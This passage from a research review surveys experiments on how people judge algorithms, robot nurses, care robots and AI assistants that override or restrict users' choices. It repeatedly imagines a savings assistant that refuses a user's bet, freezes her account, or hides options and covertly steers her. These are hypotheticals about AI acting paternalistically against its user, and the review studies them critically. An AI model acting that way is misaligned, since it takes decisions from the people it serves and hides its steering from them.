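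In each of the 2025 experiments, about 210 people compared an algorithm and a human expert side by side. The benefits and the degree of control varied independently for each option. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Choice | Average preference | Algorithm offers high or low benefits | Algorithm leaves user the final say or not |
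|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 3.75 | 4.97 / 2.57 | 3.99 / 3.49 |
| Investing £1 of real money | 4.09 | 5.11 / 3.07 | No significant effect |
| Dating, imagined | 3.50 | 4.19 / 2.89 | 4.36 / 2.66 |

Only the dating experiment showed a significant preference for the human, and it was slight. Participants there cared more about control than accuracy, perhaps because no expert can say for certain what counts as a good match. Many moral decisions resemble dating in this respect. In decisions about money, people mostly followed the higher expected return. The real-money experiment most strongly suggests that people would accept decisions by machines, since participants seemed happy to give up the final say for profit. But they risked only £1, which the researchers had just given them, and they chose the arrangement themselves.

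In the surveys by Kramer and colleagues, too, telling participants that humans could reverse the computer's decisions made no significant difference to their preferences. One likely reason is that an unnamed human held this power, whereas participants held it themselves in the experiments by Schaap and Bosse. If that is the reason, letting customers unfreeze their own accounts may increase acceptance more than letting a customer-service team do it.

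### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

Schaap and Bosse write, with good reason, that their findings "do not necessarily contradict" Bigman and Gray's. They asked whether people would use a machine to invest their own money or find a date, while Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be allowed to decide if a stranger's child has a dangerous operation. A person can happily use an investment algorithm and still want automated parole decisions banned.

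But better information doesn't remove all of the aversion. In the ninth study's equal-expertise choice, participants saw both options side by side with identical success rates, as Schaap and Bosse recommend, and 93% still picked the doctor. This sounds far stronger than an average of 3.75 or 3.50 on a seven-point scale, but part of the difference comes from the forced choice, in which people with even a faint preference for the doctor would all have picked the doctor. Even so, a faint preference shared by nine in ten people is more consistent than anything in the investment experiments.

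The evidence lacks an experiment that varies whether the decision is a moral one while keeping the benefits and the user's control the same. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they never tested whether the aversion they found was specific to morality. For now, the evidence suggests only that people have little general dislike of letting machines decide, and that they are warier when a decision is personal or puts someone's life at risk. Losing the final say usually makes them less accepting, whether a machine or another person takes it.

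### Different rules for robots

People may also object to how they think a machine reasons. Philosophers call a decision *utilitarian* when it aims at the best total outcome, even if it harms someone. The usual test is a trolley dilemma, in which an agent can kill one person to save several.

Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) uses a moral dilemma set in a coal mine. A runaway train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot could switch it to a side track, where it would kill one. Earlier experiments by their group had found that people blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

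The new experiments, the first with 633 participants, added drawings of the decision-maker. The reversal appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanlike one. The group had also found that the reversal could disappear when the story drew attention to the potential victims. In three other experiments, with 626 participants, people who read a trolley dilemma judged an AI more harshly than a human whether or not it intervened. Whether people think robots should sacrifice the few for the many therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers tell the story.

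The objection to machines making moral decisions does not seem to be purely American. Bigman and Gray speculated that people in Japan might accept such decisions more readily because they are more used to robots. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, compared Japan and the United States and found parallel patterns of blame.

The mining dilemma suggests that people may blame a machine for failing to override someone's choice. In the version of the savings case where half the money is the husband's, he may blame an assistant that places the losing bet more than he would blame a bank clerk who followed the same order. This is only a guess, because it applies a result about life and death to a loss of money. But designers can't assume that obeying the user is always the safe option.

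More broadly, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) concludes from over 80 randomized experiments that people judge machines by results and humans more by intentions.

If the 2022 paper is right, people will be less willing to excuse a machine than a doctor for an override that was meant kindly. The drone study doesn't quite fit this. If people cared more about results when judging machines, the successful strike should have helped CompNet more than the colonel, but there was no significant sign of that. People may judge blame and permission by different rules.

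### Distrust of machines that weigh consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs Because of Algorithms' Consequentialist Decision Strategies*, found that people disapproved of algorithms making moral trade-offs because they expected algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and considered this a bad way to make such trade-offs. They also objected to human employees trained to maximise outcomes, which suggests that the problem is the method of deciding rather than the machine itself.

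*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people on moral advice rather than decisions. The first had 1,008 participants in Britain. Half read about human advisers and half about AI advisers, and everyone saw both utilitarian and non-utilitarian advice. In some dilemmas, a person's death was the means of saving others, like pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley. In others, the death was a side effect, like diverting the trolley onto a track where someone is standing. People accept the second kind of sacrifice more readily, so including both kinds helped the researchers separate distrust of utilitarian advisers from disagreement with their advice.

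Overall, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they were especially wary of utilitarian advice from either. They also expected AI to be utilitarian, so people may distrust an AI adviser before it gives any advice.

Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser. This makes it harder for a system to earn trust through a series of good decisions. If the savings assistant blocks a terrible bet and the woman later agrees with the decision, she may still doubt that its next one will be right. However, the experiments measured expectations after a few dilemmas, and months of experience with a real assistant could change them.

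These findings may be compatible with those from the mining dilemma, because blame concerns a single act and trust concerns what someone will do next. Myers and Everett review evidence that people who endorse sacrificing one to save several seem less predictable and less committed to those around them. A person could think that a robot should divert the train and still not want to confide in an adviser who would do it without hesitation. In earlier research on humans, distrust fell when the utilitarian admitted that the decision had been very difficult. It is unclear whether the same admission would reduce distrust of a machine, given how little HealthComp gained from claiming emotions.

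An AI acting on idealized values need not be utilitarian, since it could serve what one person would want on reflection and ignore everyone else's wishes. People may assume it is utilitarian anyway, and they would be partly right about some proposals. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, weighs different people's wishes, which could easily sound like the calculation that participants disliked.

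### Good advice does not confer authority

People rate AI highly when they judge only the content of its moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 with evaluations by humans, without being told that a computer had written any. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

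Those participants were judging a text, whereas Myers and Everett's were judging an adviser they knew to be human or artificial. But people can be influenced by advice even from a source they would hesitate to trust. Myers and Everett describe an experiment in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma, some believing that it came from a human. The advice affected how acceptable they found the sacrifice, whether it was labelled as ChatGPT's or a human's.

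None of this means people accept a machine's authority. A reader can reject moral advice, just as a patient can reject a doctor's recommendation. Authority matters when the reader has weighed the advice and still disagrees. A woman may find the savings assistant's argument against the bet better than anything her financial adviser has told her and still resent the assistant for refusing. She can sincerely admire its reasoning without consenting to let it decide for her. Most of the people who chose a decision-maker for Jason's operation made the same distinction between advising and deciding.

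Under Raz's test for legitimate authority, by contrast, a machine's good moral advice is evidence that it deserves some authority. Few people seem to draw that conclusion. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Eom, Mackey and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. Only 20.2% agreed that generative AI systems can distinguish right from wrong, while 55.6% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Only 22.3% agreed that these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision.

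The question about right and wrong is ambiguous. Some respondents may have meant that AI gives bad answers to moral questions, and others that it gives good answers without understanding them. The second group could rate GPT-4o's advice above a columnist's and still tell a pollster that it does not know what is right. The question also did not cover what AI should be allowed to do. Polls about particular public decisions address that more directly.

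In the same survey, 65.3% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, more than three times the share who thought it could tell right from wrong. Respondents may have been thinking of the companies behind the AI. If they meant the AI itself, people could blame a machine for the results of overriding someone's choice even if they never believed it was capable of moral judgment.

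## Is the objection to the machine or to the override?

A person who dislikes a robot forcing medicine on a patient might object to the robot, the force, or the combination. To distinguish these objections, an experiment needs both humans and robots to override some patients' choices and respect others. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments, along with interviews in Finnish care homes.

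### Four versions of one nurse

In the story, set in 2035, a patient in involuntary treatment refuses a medicine. The patient's nurse is either Lena, an experienced hospital nurse, or Lena-X, an advanced nursing robot. The chief physician has said the patient must take the medicine, but the nurse knows, from experience or from a database, that the patient could manage without it. In one ending, the nurse obeys the doctor and forces the patient to take it. In the other, the nurse defies the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

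Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's action on ten statements, such as that it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. Bigman and Gray had asked whether a machine should make the decision, whereas here participants rated the decision itself.

The first experiment had 135 participants, recruited at a public library. The paper gives the four average scores only in a plot, but its test statistics imply roughly the following distances, assuming groups of equal size. Distances are in points on the seven-point scale, measured from the average score for the human nurse who respected the refusal.

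| | Respects the refusal | Forces the medicine | Cost of using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 0 (baseline) | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Robot nurse | −0.01 | −1.14 | 1.13 |

The robot nurse scored no lower than the human nurse when both respected the refusal. The human nurse scored slightly lower for using force, but the difference could easily be chance. If the two objections added up, the robot that used force would have scored about −0.2. It scored more than a point below the baseline, so most of the disapproval was for the combination of a robot and force.

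The other three experiments repeated this design with one extra detail in the story. The same calculation gives similar results for all of them:

| Detail added to the story | Participants | Cost of force, human | Cost of force, robot | Extra cost for the robot | Variation explained by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Nurse's competence | 981 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2% |
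| What happened to the patient | 267 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3% |
| Human or AI doctor | 500 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6% |

The last column gives a standard measure of effect size, the share of variation in the ratings explained by the combination of robot and force after setting aside the other factors. The shares are small, so people disagreed about these nurses far more than the average gap might suggest. The paper reports 2,150 participants in the experiments, and its main analyses cover 1,883.

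People thought only slightly worse of a human nurse for using force than for holding back. The University of Helsinki's public summary of the research, *Can robots have morals?*, goes further than these ratings by saying that people accepted the nurse's decision to use force. The ratings seem lenient compared with *Free to Fail?*, where only about a third of spectators would take away a stranger's choice. But the nurse's patient was already in involuntary treatment, a doctor had given an order, and participants were judging someone else's decision rather than making it themselves.

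A flaw in the wording may have made people judge the robot more harshly. In the published English versions, Lena "decides" what to do while the robot "calculates" that an action is better, which could make the robot sound cold. However, the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal, and in that case people judged it no more harshly than Lena.

### Competence, outcome and chain of command

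The competence experiment tested whether people rated the robot lower because they expected it to be bad at its job. The story described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. Among nurses who used force, the robot scored 0.58 points below the human when both were competent and 0.68 below when both were incompetent. Doubts about general competence therefore can't explain much of the gap, although people could still doubt that even a precise robot understands when force is justified.

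Oddly, participants in this experiment rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor and using force than for respecting the refusal. They showed no such reversal for the robot. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people want an unreliable nurse to follow a superior's orders. If so, participants saw respecting the patient partly as a professional judgement that a nurse must be competent to make.

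In the outcome experiment, the patient either died of a sudden illness the next day or stayed the same, and the story did not link either outcome to the medicine. A death lowered the ratings of both humans and robots. The robot that used force scored 0.56 points below the human when the patient lived and 0.70 below when the patient died.

The chain-of-command experiment replaced the chief physician with an advanced AI in half of the stories. This did not significantly widen the gap, although a robot nurse acting for an AI doctor should have done especially badly if people dislike automation in general. The paper reports a gap of 1.44 points, but that figure appears to be the sum of the results for the two kinds of doctor. If so, the average gap was about 0.7, in line with the other experiments.

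### Whose will the robot sets aside

In every version of this story, the nurse either respects the patient's refusal and defies the doctor, or obeys the doctor and overrides the patient. Participants generally approved of the robot's disobedience about as much as the human's. Of the nurses who disobeyed, they thought best of a robot defying an AI doctor. People evidently don't need robots to obey their superiors. Laakasuo and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Malle's group, in which people blamed a military AI less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike.

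The researchers conclude that people may want AI that can disregard orders in favour of abstract moral principles. People did approve of the robot nurse that disobeyed, but it was refusing to override the patient's own choice, and the principle it followed was respect for that choice. A savings assistant that refuses the bank's order to freeze the woman's account, because she wants it open, resembles the robot people approved of. An assistant that freezes the account against her wishes, because it has concluded that this is right, is closer to the robot they condemned. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that people will welcome machines that put principles above the choices of those they serve.

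Every nurse who used force in the study was also obeying an order, so some participants may have disliked the robot for carrying out a questionable order without objecting, rather than for overriding a patient. A story in which the doctor says to respect the refusal and the robot forces the patient to take the medicine anyway would separate the two reactions.

### What the residents said

An anthropologist read the story of the robot using force to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Their most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness, and they were troubled mainly by the patient's loss of autonomy. Many focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who could still do most things for themselves felt the threat more strongly than some who needed a lot of care and thought they would get used to anything.

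When the interviewer asked the residents to imagine a human nurse instead, they disagreed about whether that would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know she was violating the patient's wishes. Many others preferred a human because they could ask her for reasons or appeal to her sympathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

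Thirty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the residents, unlike the experimental participants, were not randomly assigned versions to compare. But the residents were much closer to the patient's position. People who picture themselves being held down may care mostly about the restraint, while people judging from a distance may pay more attention to who is doing it. If so, the experiments would understate how much patients mind being overridden by humans.

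The interviews also hint at why the robot's use of force seems worse. Most residents blamed the doctor or the programmer and insisted that the robot was not responsible. *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021) summarises an earlier draft of the research, in which participants also held the human nurse more responsible than the robot. So people condemned the robot's decision more than the nurse's but held the robot less responsible. That would make sense if they partly disliked being at the mercy of something that could not answer for its actions.

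### When the nurse insists but uses no force

In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) gave an adapted version of the story to 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal. Their patient is at home, has no cognitive problems, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, explains why the medicine matters. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. The story ends there, so the override is only verbal.

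People again found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but this time they did not penalise the robot more than the human for insisting. The robot's acceptability fell from 5.07 to 4.54 when it insisted, and the averages imply that the human's fell from about 5.25 to the same 4.54. The human's drop was slightly larger, but the difference is well within chance.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Insisting is milder than force, and this robot gave the patient a reason, which many care-home residents thought a robot could not do. Soares and colleagues also described both versions of Lena as following instructions from an AI system, which made the human nurse more like the robot. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

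Participants also rated Lena's character, and the results were mixed. The scores below are out of 7 and combine the results for the human and the robot.

| Rating | Respects the refusal | Insists on the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People thought the nurse who insisted was colder and her decision less acceptable, but they also saw her as slightly better at her job and slightly more trustworthy, which we would not expect if they simply rejected paternalism. They even rated the acceptability of insisting a little above the midpoint of 4. Many participants seem to have felt that a good nurse wants her patient to take the medicine, and also that the patient has the right to say no.

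The advantage in trust should be read cautiously. It was about a quarter of a point, compared with a difference of one and a half points in warmth, and it appeared only when Lena talked about the benefits of taking the medicine rather than the harm of skipping it. The trustworthiness scale covered whether Lena seemed reliable, sincere and honest. A nurse who openly says "I do not accept your decision" may strike people as honest without making them want to give her power over their treatment. The acceptability scale has a similar problem. It included statements that Lena was nice and sympathetic, so some of what looks like a moral objection to insisting may be a reaction to an unfriendly manner.

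The split still matters when measuring acceptance. If a company asks users whether an assistant that overrode their choices was competent and reliable, even users who think it should have left the decision to them could answer favorably.

### Penalties without an override

People disapprove more of machines than of humans for some decisions that override nobody, so the nurse experiments may not reflect a special objection to machines overriding human choices. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes a rescue at sea in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers an innocent victim. People condemned a robot for saving the two instead of the innocent victim, but they did not judge a human lifeguard more harshly for one choice than for the other.

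In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of gap in decisions about life support. In one experiment, 628 people read about a man who had been in a coma for five years and would probably never wake. They rated the decision to turn off his life support 0.76 points lower when a robot doctor made it than when a human doctor did. In a Czech version with 301 people, the gap was 0.52. In both versions, people rated the decision to keep life support on about the same whoever made it. Because the man could not state a choice, neither doctor was overriding one.

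In another of these experiments, with 830 people, a doctor helps a conscious, terminally ill patient who repeatedly asks to die. A robot that does this is carrying out the patient's stated choice, but it scored 0.43 points below the human on average. The gap was clear for three of the four ways of helping, including withholding a treatment. For the fourth, removing a respirator, the gap was smaller, at 0.29 points, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.70. Laakasuo and colleagues see this as a sign that a patient's request might remove the gap, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it does.

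So the extra penalty in the nurse experiments may have less to do with overriding than with how drastic the decision is. Forcibly medicating someone and switching off a ventilator are both drastic, while telling a patient at home that she has to take her medicine is not. This would explain why Soares and colleagues found a penalty for overriding but no extra penalty for the robot. It also suggests that people might tolerate mild overrides from a machine about as well as from a human, but want a human to make drastic decisions even when the patient agrees.

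### Who owns the robot

A machine's right to override someone may also depend on whom it works for. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports a poll on this by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one scenario, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can no longer fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, though her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, 42, who is severely obese and partly paralysed by a stroke, asks his robot for junk food against medical advice.

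In both cases, more than three-quarters of the 325 respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if it belonged to someone else. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

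Emma's need for the drink, her health and her dependence on the robot are the same whoever paid for it. Payment changes who has a claim to give the robot orders, so these answers seem to be partly about perceived legitimacy. One respondent wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property. Others looked for a compromise that left the patient some control, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together.

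The poll is weak evidence about the public. Its respondents chose to take part, and people who answer online polls about robot ethics probably know and care more about robots than most. The poll also didn't ask about a human carer, so it can't show whether people would judge a live-in nurse differently depending on who paid her wages. The difference between respondents' answers about Emma and Jack and their answers to the direct question is more informative, since the same people gave both. It suggests that people's stated principles may not show how they would judge a particular override.

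### A patient who is later grateful

None of these stories includes a patient who recovers and is glad the nurse insisted. Even in the outcome experiment's better ending, the patient's health is unchanged, and the nurse already had reason to think the medicine unnecessary. Participants never saw an override that clearly worked, so they may have disapproved partly because the act seemed pointless. Bigman and Gray's story of a successful operation doesn't show such an override either, because nobody in it had refused the surgery.

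A fairer test of idealized values would tell participants that the robot correctly predicted the patient's later gratitude. Another version could have a human nurse make the same prediction. The results would need careful interpretation, because the treatment itself can produce gratitude. A patient might be thankful for a psychiatric drug whether it restored their judgement or merely made them compliant, but their thanks would be good evidence of what they would want on reflection only if the drug had restored their judgement.

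The stories also leave out what the patient wanted before falling ill, which could matter a great deal. In a 1995 Canadian survey that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, approval for withdrawing life-prolonging treatment from someone unlikely to recover was 85% when a competent patient asked for it, 88% when a patient who could no longer decide had left written instructions, and 76% when the family asked. People gave a recorded wish about as much weight as a present one, and somewhat more than a relative's request. An AI's prediction of what a patient would want is more like the relative's request than the written instructions, unless the patient has agreed in advance to let the AI speak for them.

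## How much paternalism do people accept from software?

Ordinary software already steers and restricts people in small ways, often for their own good. Many people, for example, have driven a car that beeps until they fasten their seatbelt. Studies of such software deal with milder overrides than forced medication, but they let researchers ask about devices people have used, whereas few people have met a robot nurse.

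### Who is the parent?

Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined the term *technology paternalism* in 2006, when computer scientists were planning homes and workplaces full of small, unobtrusive computers. They defined it as "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines that cannot be overruled by object owners" (quoted in Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007, *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*). One of their examples was the seatbelt alarm. A driver moving the car only ten metres could explain this to a police officer, but the alarm would keep beeping.

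However, someone chose the alarm's rule. In *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, Nova (2008) quotes Spiekermann and Pallas's list of who that might be: engineers, marketers, and the regulators who influence what they build. A driver who swears at the alarm may really be angry with the carmaker or the government.

Spiekermann and Pallas recommended that people generally be able to overrule a machine, and that designers think very carefully before making exceptions. Nova considers this their most important recommendation, because daily life is full of events that a system cannot predict. For example, a monitoring system might call the emergency services because a grandmother hasn't opened her fridge for two weeks, when she is actually visiting her grandson. But people can't overrule a machine's decision if they don't notice it, and designers wanted these machines to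 work unnoticed. Spiekermann and Pallas wondered whether anyone could ever resolve this conflict.

Kinder and colleagues tested the concept against fieldwork in British road maintenance, where strict safety rules existed long before computers. Managers justified new devices on health and safety grounds, but workers also used health and safety arguments to get what they wanted. A manager might see a van's GPS tracker as a safety measure, while the driver might see it as a means of control, a toy or a status symbol. So workers who object to a tracker may be continuing an older dispute with their employer that a less intrusive tracker would not settle.

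### Measuring technology paternalism

Rochi and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure how paternalistic a product seems to its users. They first interviewed 15 people, one of whom felt disregarded when a device backed up his data without asking. From the interviews and earlier research they drew up 89 statements, which experts and consumers helped them cut to 28. They then surveyed 280 people in Germany, each of whom rated one technology they knew something about, such as a smartwatch, autocorrect or a self-driving car. They kept 16 statements, and the answers fell into three groups, or factors. A second survey, of 323 people, confirmed the pattern.

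The table shows how each factor relates to what people thought of the product. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link.

| Factor | Example of a statement | Usefulness | Ease of use | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting | "The technology decides against my will" | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.33 |
| Overruling | "I can't overrule the decisions of technology" | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
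| Welfare | "The technology wants the best for me, even if that means overruling me" | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

People thought less of products that seemed to limit their freedom and slightly more of products that seemed to serve their welfare. These tendencies partly cancel out in the paternalism score, which combines all three factors. The score had almost no link with usefulness (−0.09) and only a weak one with expected performance (−0.12). A company that looked only at this score could conclude that paternalism hardly matters to its customers, even though many of them dislike the restrictions and like the protection.

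Rochi and colleagues write that technology paternalism significantly affects adoption, but their surveys measured opinions that usually predict the intention to use a product, not the intention itself or actual use. The correlations also can't show causation, since a thermostat that works badly may seem both useless and paternalistic to its owner.

One of the welfare factor's four statements is also ambiguous: that the technology "is allowed to take control" to protect the user, even against the user's decisions. Someone could agree because the product does this or because they think it should. If many people read it the second way, part of the factor measures approval of paternalism, and people who approve would naturally have a better opinion of the product.

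In the first survey, the average scores for all three factors were between 2.8 and 3.4 on a seven-point scale, so people did not find their gadgets very paternalistic. The scale has therefore mostly measured reactions to mild cases. The weak link between overruling and expected performance might also mislead designers. A person can expect a device without an off switch to work well and still object to the lack of one. In experiments by Schaap and Bosse's research group, people accepted decisions more readily when they had the final say.

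### Helping and taking over

*Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of how 305 participants reacted to AI assistants that took more or less initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, meaning gentle steering by the assistant, but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. A companion study, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), found that 272 participants, given 23 mundane scenarios, most often chose to delegate part of a task rather than all or none of it.

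Participants in the first study resisted fully autonomous actions even when they did not think those actions reduced their autonomy. They may have expected mistakes, worried about their data or enjoyed doing the task themselves. Resistance to an autonomous assistant is also not always resistance to paternalism, because an assistant can act alone and still do exactly what its user would have asked for.

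People can also dislike help that takes nothing away from them. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. The help came either on request or unasked. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves, for instance by making them question their competence.

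When participants had asked for help, they found ChatGPT more threatening than a colleague, Taylor (average ratings of 2.37 and 1.83). When the help was unrequested, the ratings were 2.70 for ChatGPT and 2.83 for Taylor. Participants were also less willing to accept unrequested help, and the drop was larger for Taylor (from 6.24 to 5.46) than for ChatGPT (from 5.43 to 4.91). They were less willing to accept ChatGPT's help in both cases. People may therefore resent meddling from an AI assistant about as much as from a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that AI does worse when people ask for help because asking a colleague is part of a normal exchange of favours, which people don't have with ChatGPT.

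In their second experiment, with 571 workers, an AI add-on for PowerPoint either offered to help or announced that it had already drafted the presentation. Workers found the two about equally threatening. This seems to conflict with Mihale-Wilson's finding that people resist autonomous action in particular, but a worker can delete an unwanted draft, so drafting without asking didn't override anyone's choice. The experiment also measured injured pride, which an offer can cause as easily as a finished draft. If the woman in the savings case has already asked her assistant to place the bet, even a polite warning may suggest that she is bad with money.

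### It depends on the app

People's reactions also vary with what the software is for. Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictional apps. Participants rated how much autonomy each app left its user and how much it might frustrate or anger them. The table gives the average ratings for six apps, on five-point scales.

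| App | Perceived autonomy | Perceived reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness coach | 3.88 | 2.57 |
| Car navigation | 3.81 | 2.58 |
| Film recommendations | 3.52 | 2.89 |
| Online shop | 3.51 | 3.03 |
| Thermostat | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Social media feed | 3.32 | 3.11 |

The social media feed, which filtered what its user saw, scored lowest for autonomy and provoked the most reactance. The thermostat also scored low for autonomy but provoked relatively little reactance. Participants' comments suggest this is because many people don't know the best temperature settings, so they don't mind a machine choosing for them. One participant complained that the social media app restricted its user to certain topics. An AI that acts on idealized values would have to decide what people should care about, which seems closer to filtering their news than to heating their homes. But the differences are modest,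 and participants were guessing how another person would feel.

Half the participants saw explanations of why the app had made its suggestions. Explanations made no clear difference overall, but their effects varied by app. For car navigation, they raised perceived autonomy by about half a point and lowered reactance by 0.36, while for the thermostat they raised reactance by about a quarter of a point. Drivers can use an explanation to decide whether to follow the suggested route. The thermostat has already acted, so an explanation may only draw attention to a decision its owner had no part in. If that is why reactance rose, explaining an override would work best before it happens, while the person can still object.

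### The budget app

All of these participants could see what the software was doing, or at least what it had done. An experiment that included a hidden restriction, *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* (2025), asked 137 people to buy a T-shirt from an online shop. Each participant encountered one of five levels of influence from an AI budget app:

1. In the control condition, the AI had no influence.
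2. In the nudging condition, it steered the shopper without removing any options.
3. In the reversible condition, it restricted the choice, but the shopper could undo this.
4. In the non-reversible condition, the shopper could not undo the restriction.
5. In the covert condition, the restriction was hidden.

Participants gave feedback immediately after shopping, and again after the researchers told them about AI-supported decision-making and how it can become paternalistic. The second round helps show whether a shopper who was calm the first time did not mind the restriction or did not notice it. If her answers change once she knows what such an app can do, it becomes more likely that she had not noticed.

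The researchers conclude that people show a *reactance deficit*, meaning that they may have difficulty resisting highly paternalistic AI. The researchers regard reactance as a natural defence of a person's autonomy. They argue that losing autonomy harms people's well-being whatever the cause, but that AI is so opaque that people may not anticipate or recognise a restriction, in which case the defence fails when they most need it.

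The sample is too small to support this firmly. Each of the five conditions had only about 27 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. Smaller differences would often be missed, so finding no reactance is weak evidence that there was none. Comparing each person's answers before and after the information is more sensitive, since it removes differences between people. But participants who have just read about paternalistic AI may guess what the researchers want to hear. The control group received the same information without experiencing any influence, so if its answers changed as much as the others', the information alone could explain the shift.

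Even a real lack of reactance could have another cause. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* reports two studies of how people respond to restrictions on their freedom. When a restriction was certain to come into effect, participants viewed it more favourably than a control group did and valued the lost freedom less. They did the opposite when the same restriction was described as uncertain. A shopper who can't undo the app's restriction may likewise persuade herself that she never wanted the other shirts. In that case, she would have noticed the threat but adjusted to something she could not change. She may also show no reactance because she doesn't care much about a T-shirt.

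Sankaran and colleagues found that pointing out that an app used AI had no overall effect on reactance, although it raised reactance to the film recommendations by about 0.3 points. The cue was weak, since participants who didn't see it also mostly assumed that the apps used AI. Still, if people stayed calm mainly because they didn't know AI was involved, a reminder should probably have annoyed them more often.

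### Silence about a hidden override

People's silence about a hidden restriction is not evidence that they accept it, whether or not they have a reactance deficit. If the savings assistant left high-risk cryptocurrencies out of its search results, the woman would not complain to her bank whether she was unaware of the filter or glad of it.

To find out, the bank would have to tell her and ask. If she is angry, it may be about the filter, the secrecy, or both. An experiment could separate these by telling one group about the filter at the start and another group only afterwards. Anger that appeared only in the second group would be about the secrecy.

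Approval after disclosure would not prove that customers accept the filter either, because people may rationalise a restriction they cannot remove. A stronger test would be to tell customers about the filter, give them an easy way to turn it off, and count how many leave it on. Some would leave it on out of laziness, but if most turned it off, the bank would know that their earlier silence was weak evidence of acceptance.

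### Facts from AI, advice from people

People want less guidance from AI advisers than their acceptance of soft paternalism would suggest. *Autonomy or Guidance* (Wiesenfeld and Nov, 2026) presented participants with four designs for expert advice on health and finance. Two of them, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", prioritized good results. "Complete agency" provided only information, and "guided agency" added a recommendation. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred guided agency from human experts but complete agency from AI. Their preference for recommendations from humans fits the finding by Kassirer and colleagues that advisers who make no recommendation seem less competent.

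For AI, then, people's first choice was the least paternalistic option. This doesn't contradict Mihale-Wilson's results, because someone can tolerate an app's suggestions and still prefer an app that makes none. People may also want more say over their health and savings than over everyday chores. But they sometimes do want recommendations from AI. In Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, most people wanted the doctor to hear the computer's recommendation first. People may be more welcoming of a machine's recommendation when it goes to an expert who can judge it.

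This preference is a problem for anyone who hopes to make idealized values acceptable by starting with mild interventions. The savings assistant differs from an ordinary source of facts because it predicts that the woman would reject the bet after a week's thought. If it tells her so, it gives her more than facts about the bet, and she may hear a recommendation. If it withholds the prediction and selects the facts most likely to change her mind, it seems to respect her wish for information only, but it is steering her without telling her.

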